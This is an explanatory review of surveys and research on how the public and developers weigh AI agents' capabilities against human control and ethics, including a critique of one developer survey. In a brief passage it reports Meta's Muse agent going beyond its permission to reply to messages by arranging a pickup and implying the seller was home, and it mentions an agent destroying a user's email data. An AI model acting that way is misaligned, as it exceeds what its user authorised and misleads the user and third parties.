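# How the public weighs AI agents' capabilities against human control and ethical costs

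## What is an AI agent, and what does human control of it mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions for someone, such as sending email or making purchases, instead of only answering questions. Someone therefore has to decide how much it may do without asking. Pollsters, political scientists and economists have started to measure which tasks people would delegate to an agent, what they would give up to keep a person in charge, and which ethical costs they would refuse however well the agent performs. The results depend heavily on what respondents take "agent" and "control" to mean, and both words have several meanings.

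### From answering to acting

A traveller who needs to get from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. can ask a chatbot about fares and get a list of flights, and perhaps a draft email to a hotel, but has to do everything else by hand. An agent given the same request opens a browser, compares fares, fills in the forms, pays with the traveller's card and writes to the hotel about the late arrival. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) makes the same distinction: a chatbot helps to word an email, while an agent could in theory read a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it.

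The difference between a chatbot and an agent matters most when something goes wrong. The Melbourne trip comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by the Monash University economists Ellis and Huang (2026). A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight without thinking to rule out long layovers, and the agent follows the instruction and buys a flight with an extremely long one. If a chatbot had suggested that flight, the traveller would have ignored it, but an agent may already have paid for a nonrefundable ticket.

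An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving or watching each step. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, defines these systems partly by their autonomy, saying they "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". "Limited" is a matter of degree, and a user can greatly raise or lower the same software's autonomy by changing a setting. So people asked in a poll whether they "accept AI agents" have to assume how much autonomy the agents have.

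### Consumer agents in 2026

Until recently, respondents had to imagine AI agents. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an early consumer version, which used its own computer for jobs like planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. OpenAI has since marked that post as outdated.

In September 2026, two much more ambitious products came out. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can book travel, fill out forms, negotiate for its user and keep working after the user closes the app, and that most of what people need from it is free. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November. OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents that take over continuing responsibilities.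 At first only Pro subscribers could use them, but on December 2 OpenAI opened them to its Plus plan, which costs $20 a month according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes modest everyday uses. For example, a dot notices that a recently bought television has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

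Eleven million users is about 3 percent of the two countries' population. That is enough for researchers to study real use, but many people who answer a survey about agents have probably never given one a task and are guessing how they would feel about it.

### Five arrangements of control

An agent that books a trip can leave its user with more or less control. The table runs from most to least.

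| Arrangement | What the agent does | What the traveller does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only suggests | Recommends an itinerary | Chooses, books and pays |
| The agent asks before each action | Fills in the booking form and stops before paying | Approves or refuses each step |
| The agent acts while a person watches | Books in a browser window that the traveller can see | Watches, and stops it if necessary |
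| The agent acts alone within fixed limits | Books any flight under $2,000 with one stop at most | Sets the limits beforehand |
| The agent acts alone | Books, pays and rebooks without such limits | Learns of the result afterwards |

Asking before each action has a name that recurs in this literature, approval before action.

Real products mix these arrangements. When Muse proposes an action, a separate system called Sentinel, which sits between Muse and the internet, allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it write, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Muse asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase but does other, "low-risk" things without sign-off, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent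 that can shop*. On the Washington trip, then, Muse could search alone but would have to ask before paying. Users of dots similarly set goals and define what dots may do on their own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A feature called Wallet completes purchases with the user's approval, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). The 2025 ChatGPT agent relied more on users watching it work. *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* quotes OpenAI's promise that users could "easily interrupt, take over the browser, or stop tasks at any point".

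The main reason people would accept less control over an AI agent than they could have is that control takes time and attention. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public input on AI, points out in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that better methods of oversight can save people time, but more oversight still takes more effort.

Asking people for approval more often also doesn't reliably give them more control. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which can undermine safety. A traveller who has tapped "approve" thirty times for seat maps and baggage rules may well tap it again for the nonrefundable fare. Muse therefore asks only before sensitive actions, but then the company and the user have to agree on which actions are sensitive.

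Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, had given Meta's AI agent Muse standing permission to reply to messages on Facebook Marketplace. Robb says that Muse used this permission to arrange a pickup at his building without his knowledge. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb was away, that Muse's reply suggested otherwise, and that the buyer waited about 20 minutes and left with nothing. Robb had expected another request for approval before any visit, but Muse apparently treated the appointment as just another reply.

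People watching an agent can't always stop it in time, because some actions finish before anyone can react. Axios mentions that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, lost data to an agent called OpenClaw after giving it access to email. A stop button is most useful when the action is slow or someone can undo it.

### Who has the last word, and over what

Approval before action is easy to confuse with final authority, which is the right to make or overturn a decision, whoever does the work leading up to it. A person can have one without the other. If an agent books a flight without asking and the airline allows free cancellation for a day, the traveller has approved nothing but keeps final authority until the day is over. When an employer's travel policy fixes the flight and the agent asks the employee to confirm it with no option to choose another, the employee approves every step without having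 final authority.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish recommendation, decision and execution because each is a separate power that someone can grant or withhold. A person might be happy to let an agent book a trip but object to it deciding whether to take the trip. If researchers ask about an AI "handling" the trip, they can't tell which power respondents had in mind.

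All of this concerns control by the user, but other people have a stake too. An agent that holds tables at six restaurants until its user is ready to eat is fully under the user's control and a nuisance to everyone else. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. British data regulators are watching how Muse handles personal information, according to TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*. CIP, together with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Meta and Microsoft, has set out to ask the public what leeway and limits agents should have. These are forms of control by society, through law, the rules of other services and public consultation. Someone can want a lot of control by society but very little by the user, for example strict legislation and a personal agent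 that never interrupts them.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers met this problem earlier, in the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The word "meaningful" mattered because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls almost nothing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what the phrase requires. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They adapted this theory to machines and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

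They call one condition tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have acted differently. A booking agent fails this test if it picks the same 19-hour layover for a student with a backpack and for a parent with a sick child.

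The other condition is tracing. People must be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and the effects it may have. That person must also recognize that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Robb's keyboard shows how the conditions apply. Muse arranged the visit even though Robb was not at home, so its behaviour failed to track a plainly relevant fact. Robb did not meet the tracing condition, having granted the permission but misunderstood how far it reached. If anyone did meet it, it was someone at Meta, and most users would probably not count that as keeping control themselves.

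Neither condition requires approval. An agent that acts alone within well-chosen limits can satisfy both if its user understands those limits, while one that asks about everything can fall short if its user taps "approve" without reading. The account is therefore useful for judging systems but hard to apply to polls, because a respondent who wants "meaningful" control may be asking for any of the five arrangements except perhaps the last. It is also less helpful when reasons conflict. The traveller wants the lowest fare, the employer wants a refundable ticket and the restaurant wants no automated bookings, and an agent cannot track all three.

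### Asking what control is worth

Researchers have four main ways of asking about a trade-off like this. In an agreement item, they present a statement and ask how far respondents agree with it. In a forced choice, respondents must choose between two goods, such as a cheaper trip and a say over each booking. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between options, such as two booking agents, whose price, error rate and need for approval vary at random. Researchers can then estimate how much weight respondents give each feature. In a choice with real stakes, respondents receive the money or bear the loss that results from their choice.

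Agreement items are cheap and common, but they are the least informative of the four for this purpose. Suppose an agent acting alone gets the traveller to Washington for $1,400 on average. An agent that waits for approval loses some fares while the traveller sleeps, and averages $1,460. The control premium is the performance, money or time that a person gives up to keep control of a decision, and here it is $60. One traveller would pay up to $10 for the right to approve, and another up to $300. Both strongly agree that humans should stay in control of AI, but only the second would pay the $60. If 90 percent of a sample agree with that statement, the result does not show whether 5 percent or 85 percent would pay the $60.

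Even if a respondent agrees, the premium may not be above zero. They may have been thinking of legislation or the right to cancel afterwards, and be content for the agent to book without asking.

*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) cites a *Vogue Business* survey in which only 31 percent of respondents would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and purchase history, and 72 percent would not share card details. Muse, however, shows its user the total and waits for approval before it pays. Someone who refuses to "outsource" shopping might accept that arrangement, particularly if it saved money, so the 31 percent figure doesn't show how many people would use an agent like Muse.

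Real stakes help, but Ellis and Huang's experiment suggests that people have trouble putting even fairly simple preferences into words. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, with bonus money at stake. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. An agent that had seen only a participant's earlier choices predicted 74 percent of the new ones, compared with 71 percent for an agent that had only the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The gap is small and the choices were about risk, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people value control.

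Participants also had to choose which of the two agents would act for them. They mostly chose the one they believed was better, but they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance. So even when money is at stake, people's choices depend on what they believe about the agent. A traveller who refuses to let an agent book may be willing to accept a worse booking to keep control, or may underrate the agent. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to state how well the agent performs or measure how well the traveller expects it to perform.

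## What did a survey of software developers on capabilities, control and ethics find?

For *Will Agents Replace Us?* (2025), Nikola Balic surveyed 130 people around the software industry in the spring of 2025 about what they expected of AI agents, who should control them and how society should handle their ethical costs. Of these, 73 percent wanted humans to have final authority, but only 32 percent would never give up control for efficiency. Few surveys cover all three topics, but this one is small, and the paper contains errors that cast some doubt even on its main figures. Several much larger surveys from 2026 give a better idea of how much autonomy developers actually allow agents.

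### The respondents and their answers

Balic, who works at the University of Split in Croatia, recruited most respondents around an event on AI coding that the technical publisher O'Reilly Media held on May 8, 2025. Respondents volunteered and were not paid. Balic recorded nothing about them except their region, so we can only infer from the event that most were developers. They were probably already interested in agents. The event's page, O'Reilly's *Coding with AI*, lists Balic as head of growth at a startup called Daytona and as the speaker for a talk on designing AI for autonomous action. A public dashboard showed the results as they came in, so some respondents may have seen other people's answers before giving their own.

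On capabilities, Balic asked more about expectations and worries than about what agents could already do. When asked how soon AI could replace professional programmers, 44 percent said this was already happening for simple tasks, 29 percent expected it within 5 to 10 years for most programming tasks, and 12 percent said never, because nobody can automate creativity. Forty-two percent thought the makers of agents sometimes exaggerate what their products can do. Only 23 percent said their own organisation was deploying agents.

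Three questions concerned control and ethics.

| Question, as the paper prints it | Answers with a reported share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| "What's your preferred model for human-agent collaboration?" | "Humans should have final decision-making authority": 73% | 27% |
| "Would you sacrifice control for efficiency?" | "Sacrifice some control for significant efficiency gains": 38%; "Never sacrifice control regardless of efficiency": 32% | 30% |
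| "How should society approach the ethical trade-offs with autonomous agents?" | "Case-by-case evaluation with expert oversight": 30%; "Prioritize safety even at the cost of innovation": 28% | 42% |

The 73 percent is hard to interpret because the possible answers overlap. Respondents could instead have said that humans "must approve all actions", or that agents should work independently within "strict guardrails". But someone who wants to approve every action could have picked the most popular answer, and so could someone who would give an agent a budget and keep the right to cancel.

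The 38 percent figure probably understates how many people would give up control, because respondents could also choose to sacrifice "significant control for maximum efficiency". The remaining 30 percent either chose this option or had no opinion, but Balic's text doesn't give the split, so between 38 and 68 percent of the sample were willing to give up at least some control. On ethics, the remaining 42 percent either put innovation first or had no opinion, and the text doesn't give that split either.

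Many people saw no conflict between the two questions about control, though the questions seem contradictory. At least 41 percent of the sample wanted humans to have final authority and did not rule out giving up some control. At least 11 percent must have chosen both final authority and some sacrifice of control, since 73 percent chose the first and 38 percent chose the second, which adds up to 111 percent. These answers are consistent if people were thinking of an agent that acts first and a person who can overrule it later.

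Balic connects the results with "meaningful human control", an idea that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define, but none of the answers corresponds to their conditions for it. The answers also can't be used to estimate a control premium, because respondents had to decide for themselves whether "significant efficiency gains" meant saving an hour a week or doing a month's work in a day.

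### Sampling error with 130 respondents

Suppose for the moment that the 130 people were a random sample of developers. The 95 percent margin of error on the 73 percent would be

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 130) ≈ 0.076,

or about 8 points either way. The true figure would probably lie between 65 and 81 percent, which is still a comfortable majority.

The comparison between giving up some control and giving up none is much weaker. The margin on a gap between two answers to the same question is wider, because a person who switches from one to the other lowers one share and raises the other. For 38 against 32 percent it is

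1.96 × √((0.38 + 0.32 − 0.06²) / 130) ≈ 0.14,

so the gap of 6 points has a margin of about 14. The true gap could be 20 points in favour of giving up some control or 8 points in favour of never doing so. In people, it is roughly 49 against 42, and if four of them had switched sides, "never" would have come out ahead. Balic would have needed about 740 respondents for a gap of 6 points to exceed its own margin. The 2-point gap on ethics amounts to about three people and is best read as a tie.

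These calculations cover only random sampling error. Balic's respondents volunteered, mostly at one event, and there is no formula for how much they differ from other developers.

### Which answers go together

Balic also looked for patterns across the questions, using a measure of association called Cramér's V. It starts from the numbers one would expect if two questions had nothing to do with each other. For example, if 73 percent of people choose final authority and 32 percent would never sacrifice control, about 30 of 130 people should give both answers by coincidence (0.73 × 0.32 × 130). The chi-squared statistic, χ², adds up how far the real counts depart from the expected ones over every combination of answers. Cramér's V then rescales it:

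V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))),

where n is the number of respondents and k is the number of answers to whichever question has fewer. V is 0 when the questions are unrelated and 1 when they are as closely related as they can be. It doesn't show which answers go together, or why.

Balic counts a V of 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large, and lists five pairs of questions above 0.3. For instance, people's preferred model of control was associated with how much they trusted the makers of agents, and this trust was associated with their views on ethical trade-offs. The two questions about control are not listed as a pair, although one would expect them to be among the most closely related. Balic concludes that opinions about agents form "interconnected belief systems".

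A small group of respondents often answered "No opinion", which could explain at least some of this. People who have no opinion on one question tend to have none on the next. Suppose the same 14 people answered "No opinion" to two questions with four options each, nobody else did, and all the other answers were unrelated. V would still be 0.58, which is large by Balic's standard. The real pattern was surely less extreme, but a high V here may partly reflect which respondents had lost interest in the questionnaire.

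Balic sorted respondents into groups using a method called k-modes clustering. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the program starts with a profile for each, made up of one answer to every question. It assigns each person to the profile with the fewest mismatches, replaces each profile with the most common answers in its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The program produces the requested number of groups whether or not people really fall into types. Balic tried two to five groups and chose three, because going from two to three improved the fit most. The groups had 55, 14 and 57 members, and the group of 14 contained those who often had no opinion.

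### Errors in the paper

The three groups add up to 126 people, not 130. The counts by region also add up to 126, and their percentages are correct only for that total. Balic doesn't explain what happened to the other four. This hardly matters by itself, since four people are 3 percent of the sample.

A bigger problem is that the paper's text and table describe the groups differently. In the text, the group of 55 is worried about regulation and willing to let agents carry out decisions autonomously, while the group of 57 is already deploying agents and complains that "all decisions need human approval". The table has these the other way round. Swapping the labels fixes most of the mismatch, but not all. For example, the group that would allow autonomous decisions worries most about causal reasoning in the text, but about agents modifying their own architecture in the table. Perhaps Balic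 ran the clustering more than once and based the text on one run and the table on another.

More seriously, many of the answers in the table are to different questions from those printed in the paper. The printed question about the preferred model of control has four substantive options, but none appears in the table. The table instead gives "Fluid/dynamic number based on task", which sounds like an answer about how many agents should work together. Under the question on sacrificing control for efficiency, one group's answer is "Job security", and under ethics it is "Open source transparency". For eight of the ten questions, the table contains answers that are not among the printed options.

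The table is unlikely to be the result of a typing error, because a script generates it from the clustering results, according to nibzard's description of the study's code, *AI Agent Survey Analysis*. Balic also mentions merging similar answers about "emergent consciousness" to the question on people's concerns, but the printed question has no such answer. So at least part of the questionnaire that respondents saw may have differed from the one in the paper. If so, it is unclear where the 73 percent comes from. Balic says the data are openly available, and comparing them with the printed questions should show whether the questionnaires differed.

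Balic tried to predict which respondents' organisations were deploying agents and found nothing significant, but the analysis had almost no chance of doing so. Only about 30 respondents said they were deploying agents, while the model would have had 32 variables, judging by the printed answers. The paper also states both that some of these variables overlapped too much and that none did. The null result is therefore no evidence that attitudes to control are irrelevant to deployment.

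If the printed questions are the ones people answered, a clear majority of a small audience interested in AI wanted humans to have final authority over agents, and many of that majority didn't insist on keeping all control. The answers on efficiency and ethics are too close to rank, and the three groups are not reliable enough to use. Balic also calls the groups suggestive rather than definitive, and mentions that some respondents found the questions leading.

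### What developers let agents do in 2026

The larger surveys of 2026 mostly asked how people use agents rather than how agents should be used. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. In its *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59 percent of respondents used agents at work, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but 63 percent rarely or never let agents run fully autonomously, and 60 percent blocked them from making unapproved system changes. Stack Overflow doesn't make clear whether the 63 percent includes people who don't use agents. If it does, the figure for users may be lower.

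The invitation to that survey, Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026), asked readers whether they were "still" in the loop or had moved on to overseeing a bot that takes the lead. This wording makes close control sound old-fashioned, so if it influenced anyone, it probably led them to overstate how much freedom they give agents. It is therefore unlikely to explain why so many reported giving them little.

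The AI Engineering Survey, which the software companies Notion and Vercel ran with the investment firm Amplify Partners, reached people who are further along in using AI. It drew 1,053 responses between mid-May and mid-June. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* reports that 10 percent of those using agents let them only read data, 65 percent let them write data with a human in the loop, and 25 percent gave them full autonomy. Writing data means changing information in a company's systems, where mistakes can last. The share whose agents could write data rose from 52 percent in 2025 to 90 percent a year later, though most teams still kept a person involved. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) gives the later figure as 89 percent.

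In this survey, 73 percent of respondents said they used human approvals to manage their agents. The figure matches Balic's by coincidence and doesn't confirm it, because these respondents were reporting a practice, requiring approval before an action, while Balic's were expressing a preference about who has the last word.

Many of these engineers expect the practice to loosen. Fifty-six percent think agents will buy things without approval within five years, while 27 percent disagree. Some of those who expect this may dislike it. The sample leans heavily towards people who build AI products, and 23 percent of respondents are founders or chief technology officers. Barr Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, called it "builder-heavy" and thought that the 95 percent who reported using agents seemed high. Yaron, who runs the survey, invests in companies that serve AI engineers.

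Trust in AI seems to depend a lot on how easily people can check its work. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), its much larger annual survey, more than 14,000 people answered a question about trust. The most common answer, at 48 percent, was that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Another 16 percent trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and only 7 percent trust it for many tasks including such decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 87 percent have some form of trust, but most of them attach a condition that limits the agent's autonomy.

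The same survey suggests that developers are more willing to use AI to write code than to run live systems. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that among those who develop with AI, 67 percent use it to write code in areas they know and 61 percent to find bugs, but only 20 percent to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. A bad change to a live system may reach customers at once, whereas a developer can read and test new code before anyone depends on it. The annual survey is not a random sample either, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see it, as Our World in Data points out.

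JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tried harder than the others to represent developers worldwide. It surveyed over 15,000 professionals between May and July, set quotas by region and weighted the answers, partly to limit the influence of people who know its products. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), respondents said that agents had fully written about 47 percent of the code they produced in the previous month. Twenty-two percent of developers said agents wrote more than four fifths of their code. The proportion of developers who said this was 32 to 35 percent in China, Japan and South Korea, compared with about 16 percent in Europe and the UK. Balic's survey could not have shown such a difference because nearly all of its respondents were in the Americas or Europe.

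JetBrains also sorted developers into three groups, and its grouping is easier to trust than Balic's because it relied on one question about behaviour, with amounts that have a natural order, and JetBrains published how it discarded impossible answers and formed the groups. About 31 percent of developers mostly let agents write their code, 47 percent combine agents with their own assisted writing, and 23 percent still write most of their code by hand. The groups only reflect how developers produce code, so someone whose agent writes everything may still review every line before using it.

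Some organisations do let agents skip that last check. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of these, 56 percent either allowed some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, with no human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. The 19-point fall may partly reflect who happened to answer, and the figure combines current practice with plans. Still, the result does not support the idea that companies steadily hand over more control as they gain experience.

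None of these samples represents the general public. Developers know more than most people about how agents fail, and they usually have tools to test and undo an agent's work. Someone whose agent has bought the wrong plane ticket may have no such tools, and could reasonably want more control than a developer does. But most people have never seen an agent delete a database, so they may worry less than they should.

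## What do people think AI agents are able to do?

Most Americans doubt that AI can make good decisions unsupervised or tell right from wrong, and most think it drives, hires and gives medical advice worse than people do. They are probably right that agents aren't reliable enough to make important decisions unsupervised. But many seem to underestimate how much agents do on their own initiative, and probably also how well computers drive. The evidence is indirect, because pollsters rarely ask the general public about agents. They usually ask about "AI" or "generative AI", which many people probably take to mean a chatbot.

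### Deciding without supervision

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers used the online panel Forthright and describe their sample as nationally representative. Respondents rated statements about generative AI systems on a seven-point scale, which the table groups into three categories.

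| Generative AI systems... | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| are capable of producing reliable content | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| can distinguish what is true and false | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| can distinguish what is right and wrong | 20% | 24% | 56% |

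About a quarter of respondents chose the midpoint each time, and some of them may have had no opinion. The introductions to the questions may also have affected the answers. Respondents first read that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision", which if anything should have raised the 22 percent figure. They later read that generative AI is "a tool", which might have lowered it.

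When these people answered, OpenAI had been offering its first ChatGPT agent for about three months, and expected users to watch it and step in. Even Muse and dots, which are much more capable, need the user's approval before they pay for anything. The companies evidently share some of the public's doubt about letting agents spend money unsupervised. Programmers are often less cautious. In the 2026 AI Engineering Survey, a quarter of the engineers using agents gave them full autonomy. So assuming that AI can't make the right decisions unsupervised is reasonable for someone who can't easily check or undo what an agent does, but too sweeping as a general claim.

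The 42 percent who thought that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do had a weaker case. Some may have meant that AI obeys people, and others that it lacks initiative, but either description fits a chatbot much better than an agent. When a user asked the 2025 agent to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients, the agent had to work out the steps itself. A year later, Muse arranged for a stranger to visit Matt Robb's building, though Robb had only given it permission to reply to messages. People who expect an agent to do only what it has been told won't anticipate that kind of mistake.

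### Telling right from wrong

In another survey, far more people credited AI with moral understanding. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 US adults, recruited in April 2026 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. It found that 63.5 percent agreed that current agents have social intelligence, meaning the ability to recognise, understand and respond appropriately to people's emotions and behaviour. And 50.5 percent, two and a half times the Wisconsin figure, agreed that agents "understand what is ethically right and wrong".

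Opinion probably didn't change that much in six months. Within days of that study, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, and only 23 percent said a great deal or a fair amount. The two studies asked different questions, though. Trusting AI with ethical decisions takes more than believing it understands right and wrong, because a person can understand that something is wrong and do it anyway.

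How Mathur and colleagues ran their survey probably explains much of the remaining difference. Half of their participants used a chatbot every day. The participants were also judging the most advanced agents they knew of, whereas the Wisconsin respondents were judging generative AI in general. Before answering, they read a definition of social intelligence that gave "evaluating the morality of its actions" as an example. Mathur and colleagues don't use their sample to estimate national opinion, so the Wisconsin figure is the better guide to how common the belief is.

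Whether the sceptics are right depends on what "distinguish" means. A chatbot asked whether it is all right to read a colleague's private messages will usually give a sensible answer with reasons. By that standard, the 56 percent who disagreed in the Wisconsin survey were underestimating AI even in 2025. But an agent also has to notice a moral problem that nobody has pointed out while doing a job, and act accordingly. Muse failed to do this when it let a buyer wait 20 minutes for a seller who wasn't home. If respondents had this kind of judgement in mind, their doubts were reasonable and still are.

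People who find an agent pleasant may also overrate its judgement. Eighty percent of Mathur's participants found agents pleasant and sociable, but only 34 percent thought that agents act with purpose and follow their own intentions. When participants described in their own words what makes an agent seem socially intelligent, they most often mentioned how well it handles a conversation. Those who rated agents as more socially intelligent also tended to credit them with more ethical understanding, with a correlation of 0.55 (0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the two ratings rank people in the same order).

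Although the Wisconsin respondents doubted AI's moral judgement, 65 percent agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions.

### AI compared with people

Asking people to compare AI with a human sets a clearer standard than asking whether it is "reliable". Gallup and Bentley University have asked for this comparison since 2023. That year, Marken and Nicola's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* reported on 5,458 adults from Gallup's nationally representative panel. About two thirds thought AI was worse than people at driving, at giving medical advice and at recommending whom to hire. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the changes since then. The table combines those changes with the 2023 percentages that Fox News published, so the last column could be off by a point.

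| Task | "Worse than people" in 2023 | Change by 2026 | Implied share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | 68% | down 7 points | about 61% |
| Giving medical advice | 62% | down 5 points | about 57% |
| Recommending whom to hire | 69% | almost none | about 69% |

The share who thought AI gives worse financial advice than people also fell, by 6 points. For driving, medical advice and financial advice, people mostly moved to saying AI does the task about as well as a person, and few moved to saying it does the task better.

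Gallup writes that Americans still believe AI performs worse than people on every task in both surveys, but that doesn't mean a majority believes it for each task. In 2023, 60 percent thought AI was at least as good as people at helping students with coursework, though only 26 percent thought it was better. By 2026, 29 percent thought it was better, and this was the only task for which that share grew.

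These shifts are small given how much AI changed over those three years. People can evidently come to think AI is more capable without liking it any better. The share who said it does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026.

Driving is the clearest case in which the public probably underestimates what AI agents can do. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, and Waymo, one operator, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. Those are the company's own figures, and they don't show how its cars would perform on an icy country road, which some respondents may have been picturing. Few respondents can be speaking from experience, since only 5 percent of 5,119 adults told Pew Research Center (2026) in February 2026 that they ever ride in a driverless car.

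Many people don't expect this to change soon, either. In a separate poll, YouGov asked Americans how AI would compare with professionals in a decade. Only 22 percent expected it to be better at driving, and 43 percent expected it to be worse. They were more optimistic about creating software, where 44 percent expected AI to be better and 18 percent worse. Developers in JetBrains' 2026 survey said that agents had already fully written almost half of their recent code, although that doesn't show that the code was better than their own.

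Medical advice and hiring are harder to judge. "Medical advice" covers everything from a blister to chemotherapy, and people often disagree about who the right hire is. Some people who say AI is worse at hiring may mean it is unfair. In YouGov's spring poll, just 32 percent trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions.

### Trust in what AI tells people

An AI agent that gets the facts wrong can quickly act on its mistake. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a March telephone poll of a probability sample of 1,397 adults. Only 21 percent thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, while 49 percent said only some of the time and 27 percent said hardly ever.

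About a week later, 47 percent of YouGov's respondents said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. The two polls differ in their questions as well as their samples. Someone who trusts AI "a fair amount" could easily tell Quinnipiac that they trust it "some of the time".

Neither figure measures how often people think AI is right. If an agent gets 95 out of 100 flight times right but doesn't show which five are wrong, a traveller may sensibly refuse to rely on any of them. Only 20 percent of adults find it easy to verify AI-generated information, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Software developers are better able to check AI output, and nearly half of those in Stack Overflow's survey trusted it provided they could check it easily.

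Most people know that AI makes things up. In the Wisconsin survey, 74 percent agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53 percent had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real. Even so, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that in the previous week more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it, though many of those answers may have been about minor matters such as what to have for dinner.

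In Quinnipiac University's poll, 51 percent said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 percent said about as fast, and 8 percent said more slowly. Those who said faster may have been thinking of the number of news stories about AI rather than what it can do.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* suggests that people who use AI a lot don't understand it much better than the average adult. In July 2026, researchers gave an opt-in sample of 5,154 adults 12 statements about AI and asked whether each was accurate. On average, people got 48 percent right. Daily users got 49 percent right, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 percent of all adults.

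If respondents could only answer "accurate" or "inaccurate", a score of 48 percent is slightly worse than random guessing. If they could also say they weren't sure, and this counted as a wrong answer, the score is less poor. The comparison between daily users and everyone else is more informative, because both groups took the same test. Katherine Ognyanova, who coauthored the report, says that use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than knowledge. Confident people may also be more likely to start using AI in the first place. And a test of general knowledge can miss what people learn from experience. A daily user may not know how AI companies train their models but still know very well that an agent tends to choose flights with bad layovers.

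### Does belief in an agent's ability lead people to delegate?

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether 240 American adults would act on these beliefs. Participants completed ten rounds each of judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. In every round they could answer themselves or let an AI answer for them, and good performance earned a bonus of up to £3. The AI was simulated, with prepared answers that were right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on trips and 90 percent on pictures. After each round participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

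People who expected the AI to be accurate delegated more. The researchers estimate that someone who delegated half the time would delegate about 58 percent of the time if they came to rate the AI's accuracy 20 points higher. People who were more confident in their own ability delegated less, though this effect was weaker. Similarly, Ellis and Huang's participants mostly chose the agent they believed was better.

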